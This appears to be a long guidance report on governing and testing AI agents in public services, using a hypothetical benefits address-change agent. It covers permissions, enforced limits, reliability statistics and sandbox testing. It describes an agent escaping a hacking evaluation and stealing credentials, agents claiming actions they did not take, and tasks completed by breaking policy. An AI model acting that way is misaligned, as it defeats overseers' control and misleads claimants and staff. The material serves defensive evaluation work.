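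An accurate list of tools can still understate an agent's authority. In an illustrative case from the Government of Canada, a team meant its service agent only to draft replies and route enquiries. Some of those actions automatically marked a ticket as resolved, so during a busy period the agent closed cases and some clients received incomplete service. Similarly, the benefits agency's rules engine uses the address to calculate housing support, so an agent that can save an address can in effect change a payment. Whoever writes the statement has to trace what each tool triggers in other systems.

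### Least privilege as a design choice

Least privilege for an agent begins with the design of its tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If its only tool had been one that installs approved patches, it could not have deleted the logs, whatever the model's output.

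The address-change agent needs a tool that accepts an address, a date and the purpose of the change, rather than a general database tool. Ordinary code can supply the case number from the claimant's signed-in session, so the model can't open anyone else's case. The Government of Canada recommends read-only access by default, with permission to edit only for the step that needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking permissions only when the agent starts, because an attacker may be able to exploit an out-of-date approval.

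British advice extends the principle to networks and credentials. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations on 20 August to limit agents' access. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. The NCSC also counts credentials as part of an agent's "blast radius", or how far damage could spread. A separate program can add the credentials to each request so that the agent never handles them.

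An agent with narrow permissions has to hand more cases to staff. For example, a couple who move together may have separate claims, and an agent confined to one case cannot update both. The extra referrals are usually worth accepting in a new service, because the agency can count them and later build a tool for linked claims if there are enough.

### Levels of authority

Tsipursky's FedScoop piece proposes three levels of authority, with controls that get stronger at each level. At the advisory level, the system reads approved information and suggests an action, and a person decides whether to take it. He thinks agencies can deploy such systems widely with ordinary controls for privacy, accuracy and human review. The GOV.UK chatbot is at this level. According to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026), it handled more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its soft launch.

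At the next level, bounded agents take reversible actions inside a tightly limited environment. Tsipursky would give them short-lived credentials, log everything they do and require approval before they access higher-impact systems. Consequential agents can alter important records, write to people without review, run code in live systems, or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before granting that much authority, he would require an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, a fast way to revoke credentials and a tested incident plan.

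The ladder is one consultant's proposal, and he offers no evidence that agencies using it have fewer failures. His main example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent escaped from an evaluation of its hacking ability and took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Many failed, but it stole credentials. Because the evaluation concerned hacking, the incident reveals little about how a clerical agent would behave. It is better evidence about permissions, because software can try thousands of ways through a weak control, far more than a clerk would have time to try.

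The Government of Canada's guide uses a different scale, with four levels of autonomy. In its example, the agent at the highest level monitors people's calendars and reschedules their meetings within set limits. This agent would probably count as bounded on Tsipursky's ladder, because anyone can return a meeting to its original time. An agent that acts only when an official presses a button has much less autonomy, but it might cancel someone's benefit. An approval panel that looked only at autonomy could easily scrutinise the calendar agent more closely than the benefits agent.

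The address-change agent is consequential because staff can't undo all the effects of a wrong change. They can restore the old address in seconds, but they can't recall a letter that a former partner has already opened, and a corrected payment may arrive after the rent was due.

The agency could move these changes closer to the reversible level by having the service hold each one for three days and ask the claimant to confirm it through the phone number already on file before redirecting letters or adjusting the payment. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultancy briefing mainly about agents that citizens use to deal with public services, recommends similar measures: a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. A delay would inconvenience claimants who urgently need more support, so the agency might hold only the changes that reduce a payment or redirect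 post.

### The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is a stricter limit than the ladder sets. One reason for this advice is that developers typically train language models to produce text that people rate highly, which does not teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The model may then fill a gap with something plausible, which is a serious weakness in work that needs consistent accuracy. Errors can also spread from one component to the next, and long, fragmented logs make it hard to find the cause or decide who is responsible.

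The agencies' doubts about existing evaluations are another reason for caution. Until methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This is sensible, because an organisation can limit the damage from a failure even if nobody can measure its likelihood well.

Read literally, however, the advice rules out most transactions between a person and the state. An address is personal information, and for someone who has left a violent partner it is extremely sensitive. Governments nevertheless plan to go further. The agent that the UK Government proposed in 2025 might update people's driving licences, register them with a doctor and put them on the electoral roll in the right constituency. A mistake on the roll could leave someone unable to vote. Australia's Digital Transformation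 Agency expects agents to make services to citizens faster and more consistent, particularly in high-volume uses, even though another Australian agency led the work on the low-risk advice. In the United States, *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) offers state and local agencies a method for building tools that help people apply for benefits, and describes such contexts as high-stakes.

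Timing explains part of the conflict. The security agencies base their caution on the current state of evaluation and standards, while the British rollout would start in late 2027 at the earliest. Government Technology's *Companies invited to work with government on agentic AI* quotes a promise to proceed at each step only if the technology is safe and reliable.

The British team's early work is also fairly cautious. Kowalczyk's *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* describes an agent, running in a test environment, that chooses suitable services from a map of what government offers. The Government Digital Service's *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?* suggests showing users clearly when they are planning in private and when they are submitting information officially. Much of this kind of service could stay at the advisory level, because an agent that only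 helps with planning does not need the power to change records.

The NCSC co-wrote the low-risk advice in May 2026, but its August advice is less absolute. Turner reports that the NCSC recognises that some organisations may let agents make decisions in live systems with little or no human intervention. It asks them to decide first how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk they will accept.

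Neither the security agencies nor the British announcement specifies what evidence would show that agents are ready for more. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026), written by members from several governments giving their own views, states that capabilities are developing faster than the governance they require. An official who approves an agent for more than low-risk work should therefore record the reason for departing from the advice. A design that limits the damage the agent can do is a better reason than a good score on a test that the security agencies distrust.

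### Dividing the address-change agent into parts

Design can also reduce the new testing needed. The address-change agent is mostly conventional software, and the agency can keep it that way by giving the model only the work that requires interpreting language.

| Part of the task | What does the work | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in and opening the case | Conventional code | Existing integration and penetration tests |
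| Reading the message and letter | Language model | New tests, with repeated runs on documents whose meaning staff have agreed |
| Choosing the record, address and date | Language model | New tests that compare its choices with the right answers |
| Checking that the address exists and the date is possible | Conventional code | Unit tests |
| Saving the change | Record system | Integration tests, including requests that it should refuse |
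| Calculating the payment | Rules engine | The unit tests written for the web form |
| Writing to the claimant | Conventional code that fills in a template | Unit tests and accessibility tests |

Even if code has determined which case to use, the model still has to choose a record. A household may include a partner with a separate record, and a claimant may have one address for housing support and another for post. But the model's output is now only a few fields, which testers can compare with a correct answer. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends structured outputs of this kind because software can check their format, although a correctly formatted date may still be wrong.

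Keeping the calculation in the rules engine matters most. If a language model did the arithmetic, it might be right nearly every time, but the agency would have to show how often it failed for every kind of household. The rules engine already has tests. However, it will calculate the wrong payment if the model gives it the wrong date, so the team still needs to test the complete task.

This division also helps when a supplier changes the model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Insights* (2026), guidance on agents that staff configure themselves, notes that changes in the underlying systems affect simpler agents less. If the model only reads documents and fills in fields, the team can focus its retesting on those tasks.

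### Instructions and enforced limits

Suppose the agency wants a caseworker to approve every change that would reduce a payment. It can write this rule into the agent's instructions, or set the record system to block any such change without an approval. The two options may look much the same in a design document.

An instruction is only more text for the model to interpret. The model's output will usually comply, but testers would need many runs to estimate how often it does not. The NCSC warns that an agent may lose important constraints during a long task, when software compresses the earlier text to make room for more. It suggests repeating critical instructions, but adds "do not rely on prompting alone". The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to log, approve and version an agent's instructions. These records help an investigator establish which wording was in use on a given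 day, but they do not make the model's output comply.

The agency enforces the limit in conventional software outside the model. When a caseworker approves a change, the approval system issues a code for that case, and the record system rejects any reduction without a valid code. The model cannot produce a valid code, whatever a letter it reads tells it to do. A tester can send a request without a code and confirm that the record system refuses it. The result should hold until someone changes the software or its settings, although security testers must still check that the permissions hold under attack.

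Some limits only appear to be enforced. For example, the record system might save an address only if a field called "proof seen" contains "yes". If the model fills in that field, the check depends on the same judgement it is supposed to limit, so it is no firmer than an instruction. The same problem arises if the agent decides when a case needs approval, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave that decision to designers or operators.

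Enforced limits cannot detect whether the agent has misunderstood a claimant. If she asks for her post to go to her mother's address and the agent redirects it to her sister's, the change passes every check. The agency can find out how often this happens only by testing the agent on similar cases and counting its mistakes.

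## Measuring reliability when the same case can give different results

Suppose a tester gives an address-change agent a message from a claimant who is staying at her sister's but wants her post sent to her mother's. The agent saves both addresses correctly, and the tester marks the case as passed. One pass would be almost enough to show that a web form handles this case correctly, but an agent that gets it wrong nine times in ten still has a one in ten chance of passing a single test.

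Tests of current agents suggest that this is a practical problem. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compared five runs of each of 66 command-line tasks, using public results from five models that included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Across the five models, the first runs produced 180 passes. In 68 of these, more than a third, the same agent failed the same task on at least one of the other four runs. For Fable 5.1, this happened with 21 of 43 passes. These are hard tasks, so agents presumably vary more on them than on a routine change of address. The researchers, who work at the company Centific, also did not control the settings behind the public results.

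### From clean runs to a failure rate

A failure rate with an interval is a more useful result than "passed". The failure rate is the share of runs in which the agent gets the case wrong, and the interval shows how far the true rate could be from the measured one. The calculation is simplest when a test has no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

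| Independent runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong cases a year at that rate, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 190,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 51,800 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |

With reasonable confidence, 100 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 3 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but it could still be 1 per cent, which would mean 2,000 wrong cases a year in a service handling 200,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. Showing that an agent meets the draft British minimum of 92 per cent accuracy for benefits triage would take only 36.

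If failures occur, the team needs more runs to show a rate below 0.1 per cent: about 4,700 with one failure and about 6,300 with two. When failures are more common, the team can report an ordinary two-sided interval. For example, five failures in 1,000 runs give a measured rate of 0.5 per cent, or 1,000 wrong cases a year. The 95 per cent Wilson score interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, or about 430 to 2,330 wrong cases a year. Sediqin and colleagues also use this type of interval, which works well when failures are few.

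All these figures assume that the runs are independent, meaning that one result does not influence the next. An agent that keeps notes from earlier runs breaks this assumption, so testers need to clear its memory before each run.

### Several successes in a row

A success rate that sounds high for one run can be poor over several runs. If the agent has a 95 per cent chance of success on each run, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent. About a third of caseworkers who each rely on it for eight changes in a morning would therefore meet at least one mistake.

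*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) sets out three standard measures of reliability over repeated runs. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The similar names of the last two can badly mislead a buyer. An agent that succeeds in 95 per cent of runs has a pass@2 of 99.75 per cent but a pass^2 of about 90 per cent.

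Pass@k suits a programmer who can check each attempt and keep one that works. It is of little use for assessing the address-change agent, because the agency can't recall a letter sent to the wrong house on the first attempt, and it usually can't tell which attempt was right. An assurer who receives a supplier's score should therefore ask which measure was used and how many runs the score is based on. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which repeated 500 tasks ten times each, criticises the common practice of reporting pass@1 from a single run. According to Sediqin and colleagues, it found that scores varied by up to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was selected.

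Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in k runs in a row. Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs of one case. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59 per cent for five successes in a row, but this method overstates the chance on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five runs, out of the 20, that contain only successes, which is 55 per cent. Testers should also calculate pass^k for each case before averaging across cases. If an agent always succeeds on half its cases and succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the others, its average success rate is 95 per cent. Its average chance of eight successes in a row is about 72 per cent, but treating every case as equally difficult would give 66 per cent.

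A case that succeeds in every test run still has an uncertain failure rate. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula gives a misleading error margin of zero when all the runs agree. After five successful runs of a case, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

### Stability and correctness

An agent is stable on a case if it gives the same result when run again, and correct if that result is right. An agent that sends a claimant's post to her sister's house in all 20 runs is stable but wrong. Stability and correctness are easy to confuse, partly because stability takes much less work to test. A computer can compare 20 runs overnight, but somebody has to establish the right answer before anyone can measure correctness.

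*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of outcome consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The Princeton University researchers deliberately designed the measure to separate consistency from accuracy, so a high score alone does not show that an agent succeeds at the task.

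They ran 15 models five times on each task, covering general assistant work and simulated airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The models ranged from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Outcome consistency was low for all of them. A combined reliability score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The problem is unlikely to have gone away in newer models, given the variation that Sediqin's team recorded in Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

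Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each fragment of text. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the supplier's servers can change the calculation slightly. A benefits agency therefore can't restore the conventional regression test by asking its supplier to set the temperature to zero.

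An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tests vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of the same coding agent, with an average overall score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The agent passed 15 of 32 test points every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 were mixed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. This is a good format for a test report because the groups need different remedies.

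Comparing runs can help with inconsistent cases. The agency could have the model read each message and letter three times before the agent saves anything, and refer the case to a caseworker if the readings differ. This check cannot catch a stable error, where all three readings are wrong in the same way. Current agents do make stable errors. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task in one category entirely right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. The team has to find such errors by checking answers, and then change the instructions or send that kind of case to staff.

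### Yorke's classification experiment

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) is the clearest public-sector example. It had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, and compared the labels with those of human coders. It tested eight configurations that a competent team might choose. Some gave the model worked examples, some had it reason before answering, and one told it the historical period.

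The eight configurations had nearly identical accuracy, from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels across the configurations. An official who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to prefer one configuration to another, even though the choice could change the label for about a quarter of the questions.

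Yorke also ran her default configuration five times at temperature zero without changing anything. Pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78 per cent of labels on average, and 5.42 per cent of questions changed label at least once. For 191 questions, all eight configurations agreed on a label that differed from the human one. More repetition would not have exposed this stable disagreement. The model was not necessarily wrong each time, because some questions have no single right topic. For example, one MP asked for help for women facing violence and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders filed this under law and crime, while three configurations chose social welfare.

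The experiment also tested a rule that many agencies might adopt, sending an output to a person when the model's confidence score falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, the share of outputs flagged for review ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent, depending on the configuration. In a service with 200,000 cases a year, that would mean between 1,800 and 82,000 reviews. The lowest figure is partly a product of the method, because in configurations that reason first, the software may have taken the score before the model reached its final answer. Even so, a review rule tested with one set of instructions may not behave the same with another.

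These numbers do not apply directly to the address-change agent. The experiment used GPT-4o, now an old model, to sort questions into topics, and involved no agent, no tools and no change to any record. The five unchanged runs also took place about five months after the main experiment, and the supplier could have updated the model in between, so the gap between 5.42 and 24.3 per cent cannot be attributed to configuration alone. The experiment is good evidence that similar averages can hide different individual answers, but it does not show how often a current agent would misread a claimant's letter. That rate may be lower, because a letter usually has one correct address.

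### More cases or more runs

A team that needs 3,000 clean runs could run 30 well-understood cases 100 times each, so that staff would have to agree only 30 right answers. This would provide a lot of evidence about how the agent handles those 30 cases, but little about how it handles other claimants.

Milletarì and Kundu separate uncertainty due to differences between cases from uncertainty due to differences between runs of the same case. With *M* cases and *N* runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is τ²/*M* + *q*/(*NM*), where τ² is the variance of the true success rate across cases and *q* is the average variance between runs of the same case. Adding cases reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second. In their simulated example of 20 cases run 20 times each, the correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate cases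 gives 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

Suppose that 1 per cent of claimants using the address-change service ask for their post to go somewhere other than their home, and that the agent always gets this wrong. It would mishandle 2,000 cases a year. A random sample of 30 cases has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of these, so the team could record 3,000 clean runs on those 30 cases and miss the problem. A random sample of 3,000 different cases would contain about 30 affected cases.

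For a fixed number of runs, running each case once and using as many cases as possible gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate. Repeated runs are useful for diagnosis. After 3,000 single runs, for example, the team might rerun every failure ten times, along with a few hundred of the passes, to learn which errors are stable. It should not rerun only the failures and count later passes as corrections. A failed case can only stay the same or improve on a rerun, so this procedure overstates the agent's reliability whether or not the agent has improved.

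The test cases also have to resemble the real workload. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix, and testers' favourite cases are seldom typical. Testers do need plenty of awkward cases, and they can include extra ones if they weight the results afterwards. Yorke did this by taking 60 questions from most topics, regardless of how common they were, and then adjusting the totals. Suppose awkward cases make up half the test set but only 5 per cent of the agency's work, and the agent fails 4 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. The unweighted failure rate is about 2 per cent, but the weighted rate is about 0.3 per cent. That is 590 wrong cases a year, including 400 among the 10,000 people with awkward cases.

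### Separate samples for claimant groups

That last figure matters for fairness because an agent can meet a limit on average while failing one group of people far more often than others. If the group is small, its failures barely change the overall average.

Suppose 2 per cent of claimants write to the agency in Welsh. A random sample of 3,000 cases would include about 60 of them. Even if the agent handles all 60 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for Welsh messages is about 5 per cent, nearly 50 times the limit of one in a thousand. It could be failing almost 200 of the 4,000 people who write in Welsh each year. To claim that the agent also meets the limit for Welsh speakers, the agency needs about 3,000 cases from Welsh speakers alone, all handled correctly. The same applies to people who use speech-to-text software, people whose letters come from hostels, and any other group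 for which the agency wants to make this claim.

Comparing two groups can require even more cases. The British testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, gives an example in which one kind of error affects 5 per cent of one group and 9 per cent of another. A team needs about 630 relevant cases from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, it would need about 23,500 from each, even though the second group's error rate would be twice the first's. A finding of no significant difference between groups therefore means very little without the size of each sample.

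Few agencies could gather 23,500 labelled cases from a small group. They can test each group against the limit instead of against the other groups, choose groups where they have some reason to expect problems, and say openly which groups the evidence does not cover. Differences in wording are one reason to expect problems. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents still performed worse when someone rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. They did not study demographic groups, but people who write in a second language or dictate their messages may well phrase things in ways that the developers did not try.

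### A limit fixed before the test

The team should write down its limit before it sees any results, whoever has the authority to set it. Official guidance offers limited help in choosing the number. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI and found that they expect testing but leave most measures and thresholds to the organisations concerned. A guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times but gives no limit for how much the results may differ. Under the British testing framework's illustrative threshold, reviewers must judge more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. For the address-change agent, an 80 per cent threshold would allow up to 40,000 unacceptable results a year.

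A complete plan also states how many cases the team will run, where they come from, what counts as a failure and how many failures the team will accept. Allowing no failures can mean rejecting an agent that meets the required limit. With 3,000 cases, such a plan would reject an agent whose true failure rate is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, about 78 per cent of the time. If the team can run 10,000 cases, it can allow four failures and still be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. An agent with a true rate of 0.02 per cent would pass the larger test about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the smaller one.

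Without a plan, a team can reach almost any result without falsifying data. It can keep testing until it gets a series of successes, or fix the agent after each failure and still count the earlier successes. After a fix, the team has to restart the count, preferably with new cases, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the agent and the fix may work only on the cases that prompted it.

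Exclusions are harder to spot. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the accuracy of her default setup rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent with no change to the labels. The filter affected some subjects much more than others, removing half of the questions about public lands. In a benefits service, dropping the cases that staff found "unclear" could similarly remove a disproportionate share of cases involving the people who most need careful handling.

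Sediqin and colleagues excluded runs in which the test environment had broken down, which is reasonable for comparing models. The agency should instead report these runs separately and include them in the service's total, because a claimant whose change of address was lost in a server fault still has the wrong address on file.

Finally, the answer key must be correct. In the airline tests, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. If staff recorded the wrong answer for 0.5 per cent of 3,000 cases, a perfect agent would appear to fail 15 times, when a limit of one in a thousand allows only three. A reviewer should check every apparent failure by hand, and also a sample of the passes, because an agent that repeats a mistake in the answer key will be marked correct.

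### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots measured

The largest British exercise of this kind involved the chatbot GOV.UK Chat. In the two pilots mentioned earlier, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and 641 people later asked a version in the government's app 2,670 questions. According to the Government Digital Service, the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in the latest. The chatbot answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope.

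People asked many more questions than reviewers checked. In the web pilot, assessors scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the app pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions, generally using both subject experts and automated tools. Its report does not link the 90 per cent figure to a particular sample. If the figure came from the 1,338 app questions, the 95 per cent interval would be roughly 88 to 92 per cent, which is narrow enough for deciding whether a chatbot is worth releasing.

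The team counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the inaccurate answers covered some parts of a question and omitted others. According to the Government Digital Service's account of the chatbot's development, the team's six evaluation criteria treat reliability, meaning consistent performance and answers, separately from factual accuracy. However, the published pilot results do not include how often a repeated question receives the same answer, so an outsider can judge the chatbot's accuracy much better than the consistency of its answers.

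For a system that only answers questions, a 90 per cent success rate may well be acceptable, because users can follow the links and check the guidance. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. At that rate, the address-change agent would get 20,000 cases wrong a year.

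The pilots are a good model for collecting real questions and having experts assess a sample of the answers, but an agency can't copy the rest of their method for an agent that takes actions. If the benefits agency measured its agent by letting it handle 3,000 live changes of address, each failure would leave a real claimant with the wrong address on file.

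## Testing complete tasks in a realistic and contained environment

The benefits agency needs a test environment where the agent can process thousands of changes of address without redirecting anybody's post. It also needs to check whether each record has changed, because the model can output "I've updated your address" even when it hasn't. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends by reporting that it has booked a flight. The test should check whether a reservation exists.

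A reassuring message can hide several faults. The agent may have changed the partner's record instead of the claimant's. It may have acted twice because the first save worked but the confirmation never arrived, so the claimant gets two letters. Or it may have saved the right address but broken a rule in the process, for example by reading the partner's income details, which a change of address does not require. A tester who checked only the claimant's record would notice a missing address but not the duplicate letter or the unnecessary access to income details.

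### Completed tasks that break the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent completes a task by committing violations that a live service would have to reject. In the paper's tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, an agent's results, efficiency and quality of service were poor indicators of whether it followed policy and based its statements on data it had seen.

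*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in ordinary office work. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as preparing a new employee's handover documents, processing a refund and booking a flight. Nobody attacked the agents or tried to trick them, but none completed every task both correctly and safely. They often finished a task but looked up information they did not need, or sent it to people who should not have received it. In some runs, the agent's account of its work did not match its actions. An earlier summary of the exercise, BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*, adds that agents sometimes skipped steps or assumed that an action had succeeded. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often a benefits agent would make these errors,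 but they show that the errors can occur without an attacker.

### Checking the end state, the sequence and the side effects

To check the end state, the tester copies the whole test database before a run and compares the copy with the database afterwards. For the claimant who is staying at her sister's but wants her post sent to her mother's, the expected differences are a new home address, a new postal address, a date of move and one new payment calculation. Any other difference counts as a failure. The comparison has to cover the whole database because the agent might edit a record the tester had no reason to check. Ordinary code can run the comparison overnight for thousands of cases.

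The rules for the sequence of actions should be looser. An agent can reasonably read the letter before the message or after it, so a test that demanded one exact order would fail many good runs. The tester can instead write down the few constraints that matter:

- the agent checks the address against the directory before saving it
- it saves each change only once
- it gets a caseworker's approval before any change that lowers a payment
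- it does not open income details
- it sends the letter only after the record system confirms the save

Code can then check each run's log of tool calls against these constraints. The tools should produce that log, since the agent's own account may be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise isolating agents so that the agents cannot write to logs.

Side effects are changes outside the task. Saving an address might add a letter to the print queue, notify the housing office and schedule an overnight job. If the tester resets the database right after the agent's last message, a duplicate letter that would have printed overnight won't appear in the results. The test has to continue until those jobs have finished. The British testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, recommends deliberately triggering possible side effects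 in a simulation and looking for anomalies in the agent's behaviour.

#### Marking the runs

Baek and colleagues scored correctness and safety separately, and other testers would do well to do the same. An agent that fails before writing to anyone discloses nothing, but it should not get a good safety score for that. The two institutes therefore marked a safety check as not applicable if the agent never reached the risky step, and they tracked how often this happened. Suppose the address-change agent sends a letter in only 60 of 100 runs, and none of the 60 letters contains bank details. The tester should report 60 passes and 40 runs where the check was not applicable, because "100 per cent safe" would mislead the official approving the agent.

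For each task, the institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no checks and made them as factual as possible. For example, they preferred to check emails for API keys (a type of credential) rather than for "sensitive information", which people interpret differently. A language model did some of the marking by reading the tool calls, including the exact text that the agent passed to the email tool. Human reviewers still found gaps in how the model interpreted the checks.

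The benefits agency can avoid much of this difficulty because code can compare addresses and dates. The agency needs a person or a model only to mark free text, such as the note the agent writes when it refers a case to a caseworker. If a model marks the text, staff should check a sample by hand.

### Tools, environment and memory

Checks of the whole task show that something went wrong but may not show where. Three criteria in the Australian Government addendum on agents help locate the fault. AGT.6.2 covers the agent's use of tools, AGT.6.3 its environment and AGT.6.4 its memory. The table gives a test from the address-change service for each main point.

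| Criterion | Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| AGT.6.2: choice of tool | A claimant asks, "Have you got my new address yet?" | The agent reads the record and answers, without calling the tool that saves an address |
| AGT.6.2: parameters, the values passed to a tool | A message sent on 9 March says "I moved on the 3rd", and the letter of proof carries the date 28 February | The agent passes 3 March as the date of the move |
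| AGT.6.3: environment | An old note in the case file tells staff to send all post to a hostel that the claimant has since left | The agent uses the postal address in her new message |
| AGT.6.4: memory | The agent handles one claimant's move to 14 Mill Lane, and the next claimant uploads an unreadable letter | The agent asks the second claimant for another letter, and Mill Lane appears nowhere in that case |

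Agencies following AGT.6.2 also evaluate how tools recover from faults and whether the agent and the surrounding software duplicate each other's responsibilities. Duplication can multiply actions. Suppose the agent tries a failed save up to three times, and the code that connects it to the record system also tries each request three times. One outage could then produce nine requests. If the record system carried out some of them but its replies were lost, the claimant could receive several letters about one move. The conventional engineering fix is to give each change a unique reference and have the record system ignore any reference it has already processed. Testers can check that this works by dropping the record system's replies and counting the saved changes.

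In AGT.6.3, the environment includes data sources, infrastructure and governance constraints as well as the systems the agent uses. The criterion covers whether the environment has a bad influence on the agent and whether the agent stays within its limits. To test a limit, the tester can add a request to change bank details to a claimant's ordinary message about moving house. The agent should save the new address and pass the other request to staff. If it tries to change the bank details and the record system refuses, the claimant is not harmed, but the tester should still record the attempt, because it shows that the refusal is needed and that the agency should be careful about loosening it.

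Memory can also fail when the agent stores too little or retrieves an outdated fact. A claimant might give her mother's address and correct the house number a few days later. If she writes a month after that and mentions only "Mum's", the agent should still use the corrected address. An agent that carries no memory from one case to the next needs fewer memory tests, which is a good reason to leave long-term memory out of a first release.

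These criteria list what agencies should evaluate but include no pass marks, so the agency has to apply the failure limit it set before testing.

### What a published benchmark score can do

Writing all these cases is expensive, but published benchmarks may not be an adequate substitute. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, surveyed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use.

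The criteria come from seven established theories about public administration, automation and the spread of new technology. The tasks should be meaningful pieces of work that depend on each other, as they do in a real process. They should be realistic, both individually and in their overall mix, and should either occur in the public sector or be subject to the same requirements. The results should include cost and fairness between groups as well as a success rate. The criteria require a complete process because studies of two past failures, the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's automated MIDAS system, often found that too much attention had gone to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

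The researchers collected the papers through a keyword search and had a language model label each one against the criteria. To check the labels, they classified 54 papers by hand, with two people on each, and revised the model's instructions over three rounds.

Of the papers, 1.9 per cent reported a measure of fairness, 20.7 per cent reported cost, and 77.6 per cent reported neither. Only eight benchmarks tested a whole process relevant to the public sector. These covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefits claims.

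Some of the model's labels were unreliable. The model classed 27.3 per cent of the checked papers as based on a process, whereas the researchers classed only 8.8 per cent that way. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this overcounting makes their negative finding safer, since stricter labelling would have found even fewer suitable benchmarks. That argument fails for public-sector relevance, where the model labelled fewer papers as relevant than the researchers did (15.2 against 23.5 per cent), so the survey may have overlooked some relevant benchmarks. The main finding still holds, because only one paper in the whole survey reported both cost and fairness, and the model's labels for those two measures matched well with the labels the researchers had agreed on. Newer benchmarks may have filled some of the gap since the study appeared in January 2026.

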